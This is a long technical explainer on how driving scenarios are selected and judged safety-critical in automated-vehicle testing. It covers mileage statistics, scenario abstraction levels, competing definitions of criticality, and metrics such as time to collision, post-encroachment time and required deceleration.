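# What makes a driving scenario safety-critical or marginal in the testing of automated vehicles

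## How driving scenarios are chosen for testing automated vehicles

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver, at least in some conditions. Before it carries passengers, its developer has to show that it drives safely, and much of the evidence comes from tests in computer simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Engineers call the automated vehicle under test the *ego vehicle* to distinguish it from the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the test. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for, including roads, speeds and weather. A robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city, while the ODD of a car with a motorway driving system might be dual carriageways in daylight.

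Testing inside an ODD takes two main forms. In mileage-based testing, the vehicle drives in ordinary traffic, real or simulated, and engineers count failures per mile. In scenario-based testing, they choose traffic situations in advance, put the ego vehicle into them and check how it copes. Developers use both, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the industry largely resists basing safety claims on miles driven because of the cost and danger.

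### How many miles a low crash rate would take

Road deaths are rare per mile driven. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and asked how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that its death rate is no higher.

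Suppose the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F. The chance of getting through a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. If a fleet does complete n miles without a death, the confidence C with which its developer can put the true rate at F or lower is

C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At 95% confidence and the 2013 death rate, the required distance, n, is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. The 2025 death rate gives 272 million miles, so a decade of changes in human driving has barely changed the result.

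This is the cheapest case, because it assumes that nobody dies along the way. A developer who expects some deaths, and wants to know the fleet's own rate to within 20%, has to wait for enough of them to make the count precise: (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is *better* than human drivers is harder still. If the human rate is λₕ and the fleet's true rate is λₐ, the distance is

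n = λₐ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λₕ − λₐ))²,

where the two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. The gap between the rates enters as a square in the denominator, so small improvements are ruinously expensive to prove. A fleet that is 20% safer needs 11 billion miles, and one that is 5% safer needs 215 billion.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
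|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The right-hand columns show that the argument against mileage was always much weaker for injuries than for deaths, and events since 2016 support this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in September 2026 that its fleet had passed 270 million fully autonomous miles, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. Much shorter distances had already been informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over only 7.1 million Waymo miles that found an injury-crash rate 80% below the human one. When the gap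 is that wide, the squared term reduces the number of miles a developer needs.

Mileage can therefore establish a good deal about safety, but the evidence arrives late. Waymo collected most of those miles by operating the service whose safety was in question. It describes the record as "retrospective validation" and has a separate methodology for judging whether the system is ready. Miles driven with one software version may also be poor evidence about the next. The usual statistical models assume a constant chance of failure per mile, and as Zhao and colleagues note, a software update can break that assumption. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has hardly any miles on it.

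### What choosing scenarios gains and loses

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) reject distance-based validation for highly automated vehicles as economically unacceptable and propose that engineers deliberately vary the situations the vehicle encounters. Most motorway miles are uneventful, so a test campaign that skips them can spend its budget on situations where the vehicle might fail.

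Scenario-based testing may not find the failures that matter. Zhao and colleagues compare it with ordinary driving, which they model as a random draw of scenarios, each appearing as often as it does in real traffic. In their model, scenario-based testing divides the operational design domain (ODD) into types and tests every type. They assume the vehicle has a single fault, which causes failure in a fraction q of real-world scenarios and which engineers repair once they see it. After t random scenarios, the expected remaining failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If the fault is spread evenly over all types, chosen scenarios do better exactly when each one has a greater chance than q of exposing it.

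If a fault occurs in only one type of scenario, whether equal testing of every type or random sampling is more likely to find it depends on how common that type is. Suppose there are 100 types and 10,000 tests, so equal testing gives each type 100 tests. If the type with the fault makes up one in 10,000 real scenarios, random sampling would include it about once, so equal testing gives a hundred times as many chances to catch the fault. If that type makes up a tenth of real driving, random sampling would include it about 1,000 times, and equal testing is worse because 99% of its tests are on other types.

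A study of large IBM software systems found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers who test an automated vehicle mainly in strange situations could likewise find and repair many such faults and leave the vehicle barely safer. Passing every chosen scenario does not establish a crash rate either. To calculate one, engineers have to multiply the failure probability within each scenario type by that type's share of real driving, then add up the products. The shares come from traffic data, not the tests.

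In practice, companies combine these methods. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies in six countries, who said they take scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded drives and synthetic generation. They use simulation to run dangerous scenarios and large numbers of tests, proving grounds to test real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions, and public roads to test interactions that the simulator may not reproduce.

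Regulators have settled on a similar mixture. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for a companion technical regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as parts of validation. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises draft guidance for the two regulations, which covers performance requirements for "nominal, critical, and failure situations".

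### Scenes, scenarios and three levels of detail

A *scene* is the state of things at one instant: the road and its surroundings, everything that moves, and what each road user takes its own state to be. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over a stretch of time. Most of the field uses wording that goes back to Ulbrich and colleagues in 2015. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) restates it, specifying that a scenario needs at least two scenes, the actions and events that link them, and the actors' goals. For example, a lane change is a scenario, and a photograph of the car halfway across the lane marking shows one of its scenes.

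People use "scenario" for descriptions that vary widely in precision, from a phrase in a meeting to a file that a simulator can run. Menzel and colleagues sorted these uses into three levels and illustrated all three with the same example.

A *functional scenario* is a description in words. One example is a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. Experts can discuss the scenario and vary it by swapping terms, such as "three-lane" for "two-lane" or "straight" for "curve", but they cannot run it as a test.

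A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius, and the two vehicles' positions along the road, and gives each a range. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. The ranges can have probability distributions that show how often each value occurs in real traffic. The scenario can also include correlations between parameters, such as the tendency of wide lanes to occur with gentle curves.

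A *concrete scenario* has one value for every parameter, so it can be run in a simulator or on a test track. Engineers turn it into a *test case* by adding the behaviour they expect of the vehicle or another pass criterion.

Geometrically, a logical scenario with n parameters is a box in n-dimensional space, and a concrete scenario is a single point in it. Continuous ranges contain infinitely many points, so testers have to choose which ones to run. A grid with ten values per parameter gives 1,000 tests for three parameters and ten billion for ten. Menzel and colleagues note that their truck needs far more parameters than they show, such as its weight and engine power. A coarser grid needs fewer tests but leaves larger gaps between them. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that these gaps may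 contain the rare combinations of values that lead to dangerous outcomes.

Engineers can also work upwards from concrete scenarios to logical ones. They can cut a recorded drive into concrete scenarios and, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes, assign each one to an existing logical scenario if its values fit, or create a new one if they do not. The ODD fits the same scheme because it is also a space of scenarios. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes an ODD described in words from one defined by parameters, and names the mismatch between them as a major source of incomplete specifications. For example, "light rain" in a design document may not cover the same weather as a rainfall range in a simulator.

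The division into functional, logical and concrete scenarios is less clear in practice. Some authors add an "abstract" level between functional and logical, for descriptions that a machine can read but that have no numbers yet. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) also distinguishes two meanings of "concrete": a scenario may fix every trajectory, or only every attribute in a list. A recorded drive is concrete in the first sense, and its outcome is known. A test scenario usually can't fix every trajectory, because the test is meant to discover how the ego vehicle responds. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) therefore calls the outcome of a concrete scenario hypothetical. Calling a scenario dangerous can thus refer to its starting position or to what happened, and one vehicle may collide where another, given the same starting position, drives on without incident.

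### From a definition to a list of tests

Developers cannot run every concrete scenario, so they need a rule for choosing among them. One approach samples scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, which has much of the inefficiency of testing by mileage. The other searches for *critical* scenarios, roughly the dangerous or demanding ones, though the exact meaning is disputed. This search always starts with a definition of what makes a scenario matter. A metric, which is a function that assigns each scenario a number, then serves as a proxy for the definition. A threshold on that number determines which scenarios are labelled critical, and those scenarios become the test set.

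Neurohr and colleagues write the later steps out formally. Take a logical scenario L and a concrete scenario C within it. A simulator S runs C and produces a time series S(C), a record of positions, speeds and so on at successive instants. A criticality metric κ maps that record to a number between 0 and 1, and C counts as critical when the number reaches the threshold c:

critical part of L = all C in L for which κ(S(C)) ≥ c.

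The parameters and ranges in L, the simulator, the metric and the threshold on the right-hand side are all choices, and changing any of them can change which scenarios count as critical, even if the road stays the same. The choice of ego vehicle can also change the result, though less visibly, because the vehicle's behaviour affects the record from which the metric is computed.

Later steps do not correct errors made in earlier ones. If L has no parameter for a wet road, no search through L will find a crash that depends on one, however good the metric. If the metric measures only one kind of danger, scenarios with other kinds get low values and drop out of the test set, which is why Neurohr and colleagues expect that several metrics will be necessary. The critical part of L may also consist of separate regions. A search algorithm that climbs towards higher values can explore one region thoroughly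 and never reach another, so the developer can no longer claim to have tested all the critical cases.

The metric and threshold used to select tests can also determine whether a test is passed, with κ below c counting as a pass. A badly chosen threshold can then distort both the selection of tests and their results.

A vehicle need not be judged on each run separately. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020), who worked on a scenario database for vehicle approval, let a single run fail a vehicle if it breaks a firm rule, such as causing a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably. For outcomes that are tolerable if rare enough, they combine the severity scores from many concrete scenarios into one decision on the functional scenario as a whole, weighted by how often that scenario occurs on the road. The test set may then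 include an unavoidable crash without failing every vehicle tested on it.

The example used throughout, described in words, is a slower car cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle on a motorway. The logical scenario gives ranges for the two speeds and for the distance between the vehicles at the moment of the cut-in. In the concrete scenario, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) cuts in 25 m ahead.

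Engineers can agree on all three numbers and still disagree about whether the case is critical, because they use different definitions of the term. A definition based on how soon the vehicles would collide may give a different answer from one based on how hard the ego vehicle must brake, or on whether a competent human driver would have coped.

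## Competing meanings of a critical scenario

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) note in their review, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, that "criticality" is ambiguous in both science and industry, and they choose a definition for their own purposes. Existing definitions fall roughly into four groups, based on risk, the mere possibility of harm, how hard a crash is to avoid, or what happened to the vehicle in the test.

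### Four families of definition

The review uses a risk definition from German research on verifying automated vehicles, restated by Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*. It defines criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued", so danger to a cyclist counts along with danger to the ego vehicle. Three remarks narrow the definition. First, an assessor has to consider how likely and how serious the harm is, how the road users move and behave, and what limits their actions. Second, the assessment extends only until the road users have done what they intended, such as completing a lane change. Third, criticality rises as fewer actions remain that would avoid harm. The definition applies to a situation at one moment, so an assessor has to aggregate over time to get a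 value for a whole scenario, for instance by taking the value at the worst moment.

The word "continued" is ambiguous. If it means that both vehicles in the example cut-in hold their speed, the ego vehicle closes the 25 m gap at 10 m/s and they collide after 2.5 seconds. If it means that both go on behaving as drivers normally do, the ego vehicle brakes and the risk is small. The remark about behaviour favours the second reading, but the estimated risk then depends on whose behaviour the model describes.

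Zhang and colleagues use a broader definition in their literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*. They call a scenario critical if it causes "potential risks of harm" that a safety analysis needs to consider explicitly. They acknowledge that ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines risk by likelihood and severity, but they include every scenario that may lead to harm. Criticality is therefore a yes-or-no matter, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a broken wrist and a near-certain head-on crash both count. The only filter is an analyst's judgement of what needs considering.

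The review is more useful where it divides a critical scenario into two components. The first is a *triggering condition*, such as glare that makes a camera miss the vehicle ahead. The second is a *safety-critical operational situation*, such as following that vehicle closely on a motorway. Glare may do no harm on an empty road, and software that tracks objects between camera frames will probably compensate for a detection missed in a single frame.

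Tulpule, Chen and Vaidya (2022), in *Criticality Assessment of Simulation-Based AV/ADAS Test Scenarios*, define criticality as the "difficulty level of the safety maneuver". They sort scenarios into three bands. In an under-critical scenario the vehicle may need to do nothing, in an over-critical one no action can prevent the crash, and critical scenarios lie in between. The example cut-in is mildly critical because the ego vehicle has to lose 10 m/s before the gap closes, which takes steady braking of 2 m/s² if it reacts at once. If the car enters only 4 m ahead, the ego vehicle has to brake at 12.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so the scenario is over-critical unless there is room to swerve. If the car enters at 35 m/s, faster than the ego vehicle, it pulls away and the scenario is under-critical.

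How difficult a scenario is depends on who is driving, so Tulpule and colleagues want a measure that is independent of the driver. They use optimal control to find the best sequence of actions that the vehicle's physics and the surroundings allow. They then calculate the probability of a crash when the model's parameters and the control actions vary slightly, and derive a measure over the whole range of scenario parameters. A scenario that the vehicle can escape only with perfect timing should therefore rate as more difficult than one that leaves room for error.

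The outcome definition classifies a scenario by what the tested vehicle did. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, call a scenario safety-critical if the ego vehicle "either causes or nearly causes a collision", or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one. The last criterion concerns difficulty, so their definition combines two families. Other researchers adopt the outcome definition through their choice of measure. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a generator of dangerous scenarios, measures how safety-critical its scenarios are by the tested vehicles' collision rate, which averages 0.893 across eight base scenarios.

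### The situation alone, or the situation with a particular system

These definitions differ on two questions that the literature often merges. The first is whether criticality depends only on the traffic situation, and so would be the same for any vehicle, or also on the particular system facing it. The second is whether people judge criticality in advance or after seeing what happened.

The difficulty definition comes closest to describing the situation alone, but even optimal control needs a model of the vehicle, because a lorry cannot manoeuvre like a sports car. Neurohr and colleagues take an intermediate position by analysing criticality for a class of automated driving systems, so the results apply to any vehicle of that class in the same surroundings. Another approach measures the room left to the ego vehicle. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe earlier methods of this kind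 in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. These methods alter the surrounding traffic to shrink the area where the ego vehicle can drive. Calculating that area does not depend on any particular planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed.

Under the outcome definition, criticality depends on both the scenario and the system being tested. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) showed how much the system can matter in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*. They built three variants of one lane-change system. Variant A planned with a 0.5-second gap to other cars and variant B with a 1.2-second gap. Variant C was B with a more sluggish speed controller. For each variant, a search algorithm ran 400 simulations of a lane change and kept the one with the smallest margin above a minimum safety distance,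 counting violations as negative margins. Hauer and colleagues then ran every variant in all three scenarios. The table gives the margins in metres.

| Scenario found by searching against | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Variant B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Variant C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

An engineer who tested variant A only in the scenarios found for B and C would see no violation, although A falls 14 m short of the safety distance in another lane change. In the worst scenario for C, A keeps 20 m more than the safety distance. The experiment covers one manoeuvre and one planner design, and reuse did work for C, whose fault appears in all three scenarios. Hauer and colleagues accept that developers may reuse tests if they can show that the tests are still good, for example because the driving behaviour has not changed. In later work,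 Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that testing directly with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

Newer work on learned planners is divided. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compares two planners on 25 scenarios, with and without a car that cuts in and brakes. The planner that scored higher in ordinary driving (84.65 against 80.49) lost more points when the other car cut in and braked. *ScenePilot*, by contrast, reports that its scenarios cause failures in three controllers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains an attacking road user against one planner and then swaps in others. The main score, which concerns whether responsibility for the encounter can be attributed, was still 87.8% with a closely related planner and 86.0% with one that has a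 different architecture.

These results are compatible if some scenarios exploit weaknesses specific to one planner while others leave so little room that most planners fail. But transfer alone is weak evidence of a good test, because an unavoidable crash would defeat every planner. Testers also have to show that the crash was avoidable. Zeng and colleagues consider a scenario valid only if the ego vehicle has a legitimate response once the attack is observable, and their generator produces that response. In one of their cut-ins, the ego vehicle escapes by braking at 2.8 m/s².

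### Judging in advance or in hindsight

The risk definition concerns what could follow from each scene, whereas the outcome definition can be applied only to a finished run. Westhofen and colleagues divide metrics similarly. Some assign a number to one scene at one time, while others cover a whole scenario and so are partly retrospective.

Whether criticality is judged before or after a run is independent of whether it is judged for one system or for any vehicle. Before a run, an engineer can estimate the probability that a particular software version will crash in the scenario. After a drive, the engineer can search the recording for the moment that left the least room for any vehicle.

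Defining a scenario as critical because the system crashed in it causes two problems. First, the statement that the system crashes in critical scenarios becomes circular. Second, a scenario stops being critical once a software update prevents the crash, so the test set loses scenarios with each fix, including those that would show whether a later version has brought the fault back.

### Four hard cases

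The definitions agree about a car that brakes late and hits the one in front. They come apart on less ordinary cases.

| Case | Risk if continued | Potential harm | Difficulty of avoidance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash that nobody could avoid | Critical | Critical | Over-critical | Critical |
| A close pass that both drivers intended | Low if the model includes their intentions | Critical if harm was possible | Under-critical | Not critical |
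| A hidden pedestrian who never steps out | Critical in advance | Critical | Under-critical as it happened | Not critical |
| A simple scene that one system misperceives | Depends on the perception assumed | Critical for that system | Easy | Critical if it crashes |

The first and third columns differ most on unavoidable crashes. When no action can avoid harm, the risk definition gives a high value, especially if the harm is severe, while the difficulty definition puts the scenario outside the critical band. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) cites Sun and colleagues, who excluded such cases as meaningless for testing, and calls the exclusion debatable. Two of the practitioners interviewed for the paper pointed out that a system can still limit the damage, which is a good reason to keep some of these cases.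 A car that hits an obstacle at 5 m/s has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 15 m/s, but a test that records only whether a crash occurred would not distinguish the two.

In the close pass, two drivers meet in a narrow street, slow down and pass with 20 cm between their mirrors. An assessor who knows what both intend sees little risk, and the period to assess ends once they are past each other. An assessor who extrapolates their paths with a small steering error may predict a collision. Neither driver has to take evasive action, which makes the pass under-critical, but the calculation that Tulpule and colleagues propose could still give a sizeable crash probability because it allows for small variations in control. The outcome definition gives conflicting results, because no collision or extreme manoeuvre occurs, but the pass looks very dangerous when judged by minimum distance,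 which Zhou and colleagues also allow as a measure of criticality.

If a pedestrian stays behind a parked van, a car that slows down and a car that speeds past both avoid a collision, so the outcome does not show that the second relied on luck. The trade outlet Autonomous Vehicle International uses a similar example, a cyclist hidden by a parked truck, and calls it safety-critical before asking when it becomes dangerous. The risk definition handles this case well if the assessor gives the pedestrian some probability of stepping out. An assessor who works from a recording and treats the pedestrian's actual behaviour as certain will find no risk.

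Neurohr and colleagues call a blocked view, or occlusion, a *criticality phenomenon*, a factor associated with increased criticality. They summarise a study in which Babisch and colleagues searched 15,417 urban accident cases in GIDAS, a German accident database, and found a relative frequency of 22.9% for occlusion. Babisch and colleagues put accidents that involve occlusion and at least one serious injury at 32.6 per billion kilometres driven. That rate depends on both how often views are blocked and how dangerous each blocked view is. Accident records cannot separate the two, because they leave out blocked views that did not lead to an accident.

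The last case is an easy scene that one system gets wrong, such as a stationary car on a clear road that its camera fails to detect in low sun. The difficulty definition gives a low value because an optimal controller that knows about the car can stop in time. Under the risk definition, the result depends on what the assessor assumes the vehicle can see. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish three levels of perception. *Perfect perception* is an error-free view of everything relevant to the driving task, *perception with perfect technology* is error-free within the limits of an idealised sensor, and *perception with real technology* includes the errors of an actual product. The stationary car is a problem only at the third level, where they say engineers can characterise phenomena only for a specific implementation. The hidden pedestrian is already a problem at the second level, because even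 a flawless camera could not see through the van.

Zhang and colleagues' two components suit this case best. The low sun is the triggering condition, and approaching the stationary car at speed is the operational situation. Keeping them separate also helps avoid treating every perception error as dangerous. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that errors in an AI component do not necessarily affect how the whole system behaves.

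### What practitioners mean by the term

Song and colleagues interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden between May and November 2022, in ten online sessions of about an hour each. They recruited most of the interviewees through their own contacts and through recommendations. Nine of the interviewees had more than ten years of professional experience. The interviewers asked what "critical scenario" meant before presenting any published definition, so the answers should reflect the interviewees' own usage.

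Ten of the 13 said that critical scenarios are relevant to safety and could expose road users to harm, which is close to the potential-harm definition and just as broad. An engineer responsible for sensor performance called a scenario critical if any function fails in it, such as a sensor missing an object. Two people interviewed together said that every relevant scenario is critical while the technology is immature. Answers also differed between interviews at one large vehicle manufacturer. One pair preferred the term "edge cases" and wanted to find the boundaries of the system's performance, while an engineer who worked on virtual testing meant extremely improbable scenarios.

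One interviewee said the problem with the outcome definition is that "we don't know if a scenario is critical or not until we test it". The interviewee concluded that developers should treat all relevant scenarios as critical, but then criticality can't help them choose which of those scenarios to test.

The interviews also support the view that whether a scenario is critical depends on the system being tested. Companies use different sensors and different strategies for avoiding hazards, so a scenario that is critical for one company may not be for another, even when their systems do the same job. Scenarios that are critical for human drivers may not be critical for automated vehicles either, since software does not get drunk or tired. Two interviewees said they concentrate on critical scenarios only once a system is mature, because an early version may fail in even the simplest scenarios.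 The interviews covered only thirteen people in one country, so they do not establish how common each usage is across the industry, but the answers varied enough that a company using another's database of "critical" scenarios would need to ask what the label meant.

### When "critical" also means rare or unfamiliar

Zhou and colleagues widen the term further in their December 2025 survey. They write in the glossary that people often call a safety-critical scenario a "corner case", a "long-tail event" or an "out-of-distribution" scenario, and they treat these terms as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues had also found writers using "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms for critical scenarios, but listed separate definitions in which rarity plays a large part.

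The four terms describe different properties. A safety-critical scenario is dangerous, and a long-tail scenario is rare. A corner case usually involves an unusual combination of conditions. An out-of-distribution scenario is unlike those in a particular dataset, normally the one used to train a model, so the same scenario can be out-of-distribution for one company and familiar to another. A carnival procession crossing the road at walking pace may be rare and absent from the training data without being especially dangerous, while hard braking in a motorway queue is dangerous but happens every day.

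Treating the terms as synonyms hides that second kind of scenario. A team that searches for unusual data and reports what it finds as safety-critical can miss common dangers, and the accident records suggest that these matter a lot. In the GIDAS study, road users whose planned paths cross had a relative frequency of 55.1%, and strong braking and junctions were also among the factors linked to the most accidents. Those factors rank high partly because drivers meet them so often, which is also why a search for unusual data would miss them.

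Definitions of criticality can also mix in complexity. Zhou and colleagues propose three levels of scenario difficulty (benign, conflict-prone and safety-critical) and include the number of interacting road users among the indicators. But a scenario with few road users can still be critical. The example cut-in involves only two vehicles, and a collision becomes unavoidable if the gap is short enough.

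The international standard ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the evaluation of scenarios and their conversion into test cases. Its scope, as reproduced by the British standards body BSI, lists frequency, criticality and complexity as separate examples of criteria for evaluating test cases. The standard applies to systems at Level 3 and above, which can take over the whole driving task in at least some conditions. It places the prioritisation of scenarios before the tests, and the evaluation of coverage and exposure (how often a scenario occurs in real traffic) after them. An annex describes how to rank tests by several criteria at once. A developer who assesses the criteria separately can give high priority to a cut-in that is simple, common and dangerous, but still has to decide which meaning of criticality to use in the ranking.

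## Measuring closeness to collision and the effort needed to avoid it

Most criticality metrics are kinematic, meaning that engineers calculate them from road users' positions, speeds and accelerations. Closeness metrics measure how near a collision is, usually in seconds. Effort metrics measure how much the ego vehicle would have to do to prevent it, such as how hard it would have to brake. Effort metrics fit the definition of criticality as difficulty fairly directly, but closeness metrics can stand in for risk only if nearer collisions are also more likely.

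Westhofen and colleagues reviewed 43 metrics. Most require a prediction of where road users will go next, so two engineers using the same formula can get different results.

### Time to collision

The *time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both moved as predicted. Hayward, a traffic researcher in Pennsylvania, introduced it in 1972. For a vehicle following another in the same lane, with both at constant speed,

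TTC = gap / closing speed,

where the gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. In the example cut-in, the TTC is 25 / (30 − 20) = 2.5 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the formula predicts no collision and the TTC is infinite by convention.

Lin and Althoff (2023), in *CommonRoad-CriMe*, an open-source toolbox for calculating such metrics, also give a version for constant acceleration. It takes the earliest time t at which

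gap − closing speed × t + ½ × a × t² = 0,

where a is the leader's acceleration minus the follower's. Suppose the ego vehicle in the example is already braking at 2 m/s² and the other car holds its speed. The equation becomes 25 − 10t + t² = 0, and the bumpers just touch after 5 seconds. With slightly firmer braking there is no solution, so the TTC jumps from 5 seconds to infinity although the motion has hardly changed.

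A situation can be dangerous even when its TTC is infinite. A car travelling 5 m behind another on a motorway, both at 30 m/s, has an infinite TTC until one of them changes speed. *Time headway*, the gap divided by the follower's speed, covers this case. It is 0.17 seconds for the tailgating car and 0.83 seconds for the ego vehicle in the cut-in. Regulators in several countries use headway in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines.

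A finite TTC can also be misleading, because very different situations can have the same value. A car that creeps towards another at 1 m/s from 2.5 m away has a TTC of 2.5 seconds, the same as the cut-in at motorway speed. The creeping car needs only light braking to avoid a collision, and a collision would do little damage.

Engineers who want to account for damage use a separate measure such as *delta-v*, a vehicle's change in speed during a crash. For a rear-end crash in which the vehicles end up moving together, it equals the closing speed at impact multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. Westhofen and colleagues cite a model by Joksch in which the probability of a death in a two-vehicle crash is about (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴. Two equally heavy cars that collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s each have a delta-v of 5 m/s, which gives a probability of about 0.06%. Doubling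 the closing speed multiplies that probability by 16, to about 1%.

### Crossing paths

TTC works best when one vehicle follows another. At an intersection, TTC calculated at constant velocity is often infinite, because road users whose paths cross collide only if they occupy the crossing point at the same time.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving north and another car is driving east, both at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle is 30 m from the point where their paths cross, and the other car is 32 m from it. If the calculation treats each vehicle as a point, the ego vehicle arrives after 3.0 seconds and the other car after 3.2, so they never meet and the TTC is infinite. But cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide would collide after about 2.9 seconds.

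Using rectangles instead of points corrects that error but leaves the result very sensitive to small changes. If the other car starts 40 m away, it misses the ego vehicle by less than 0.4 seconds and the TTC is again infinite. Raising its speed from 10 to 11.2 m/s brings the TTC down to 3.3 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues suggest predicting several trajectories for each road user, which makes the calculation more likely to find a contact.

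Some researchers avoid infinite TTC values by using a different formula under the same name. *HERMES* (2026), which presents a model for predicting conflicts at signalised intersections, calculates TTC as the straight-line distance between two approaching road users divided by the size of their relative velocity. With the other car 40 m from the crossing point, that distance is 50 m and the relative speed is 14.1 m/s, so this TTC is 3.5 seconds, whereas the standard TTC is infinite. But this formula also gives finite values when the paths do not lead to contact. Two cars approaching each other in opposite lanes at 15 m/s each have a TTC of 1.7 seconds when they are 50 m apart, even if they pass without incident. Readers therefore need to know which formula was used to interpret a TTC reported for an intersection.

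*Post-encroachment time* (PET) needs no prediction at all. An analyst marks the conflict area, where the paths cross, and measures how long it stays empty between the two road users:

PET = time the second enters − time the first leaves.

If a car leaves the conflict area 12.0 seconds into a recording and a cyclist enters it at 13.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. The result depends on the area the analyst chooses. A larger area gives a shorter PET, because the first road user leaves it later and the second enters it earlier. PET also does not reflect how the gap came about. If a car brakes violently for a cyclist, stops just short of the conflict area and waits ten seconds before moving off, the PET is long and the encounter looks harmless.

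PET can be calculated only after both road users have passed. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) therefore recommend it for analysing crossing conflicts, including those involving pedestrians and cyclists, but not for preventing them. They find that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict, and they recommend one-dimensional TTC for conflicts between vehicles travelling one behind the other.

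A predictive version compares the times at which two road users are expected to reach the crossing point. For the cars that start 30 m and 40 m away, the predicted gap is 1.0 second, while the TTC is infinite. A small predicted gap is not always dangerous, because two cars that are both ten seconds from the crossing point have a predicted gap of zero but plenty of time to adjust.

As an example, Westhofen and colleagues chose metrics for a left turn across oncoming traffic. They dropped time to collision and the measures built on it because a simple motion model might not predict a collision for long enough. They kept post-encroachment time, its predictive version and several measures of required acceleration. They based these choices on their own judgement and call for experiments to confirm or refute such assessments.

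### How hard the ego vehicle has to brake

*Required deceleration* is the constant braking that just prevents a predicted collision. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed,

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap).

The formula follows from the distance the ego vehicle gains on the other car while braking. At a braking rate b, the ego vehicle needs 10/b seconds to lose its excess speed of 10 m/s. It closes in at an average of 5 m/s during that time, so the gap shrinks by 50/b metres. Setting this equal to 25 m gives b = 2 m/s². The creeping car with the same TTC needs only 0.2 m/s².

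As the ego vehicle delays braking, its TTC falls steadily, while the required deceleration rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If the vehicle does nothing for a second, its TTC falls from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds and the required deceleration rises from 2 to 3.3 m/s². After another second, the TTC is 0.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 10 m/s².

That steep rise makes it hard to distinguish real emergencies from faulty data. *HERMES* leaves out required decelerations above 10 m/s² because they are more likely to reflect errors in the recorded trajectories. The rule is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it can remove the last moments before a real crash, when the required deceleration approaches infinity.

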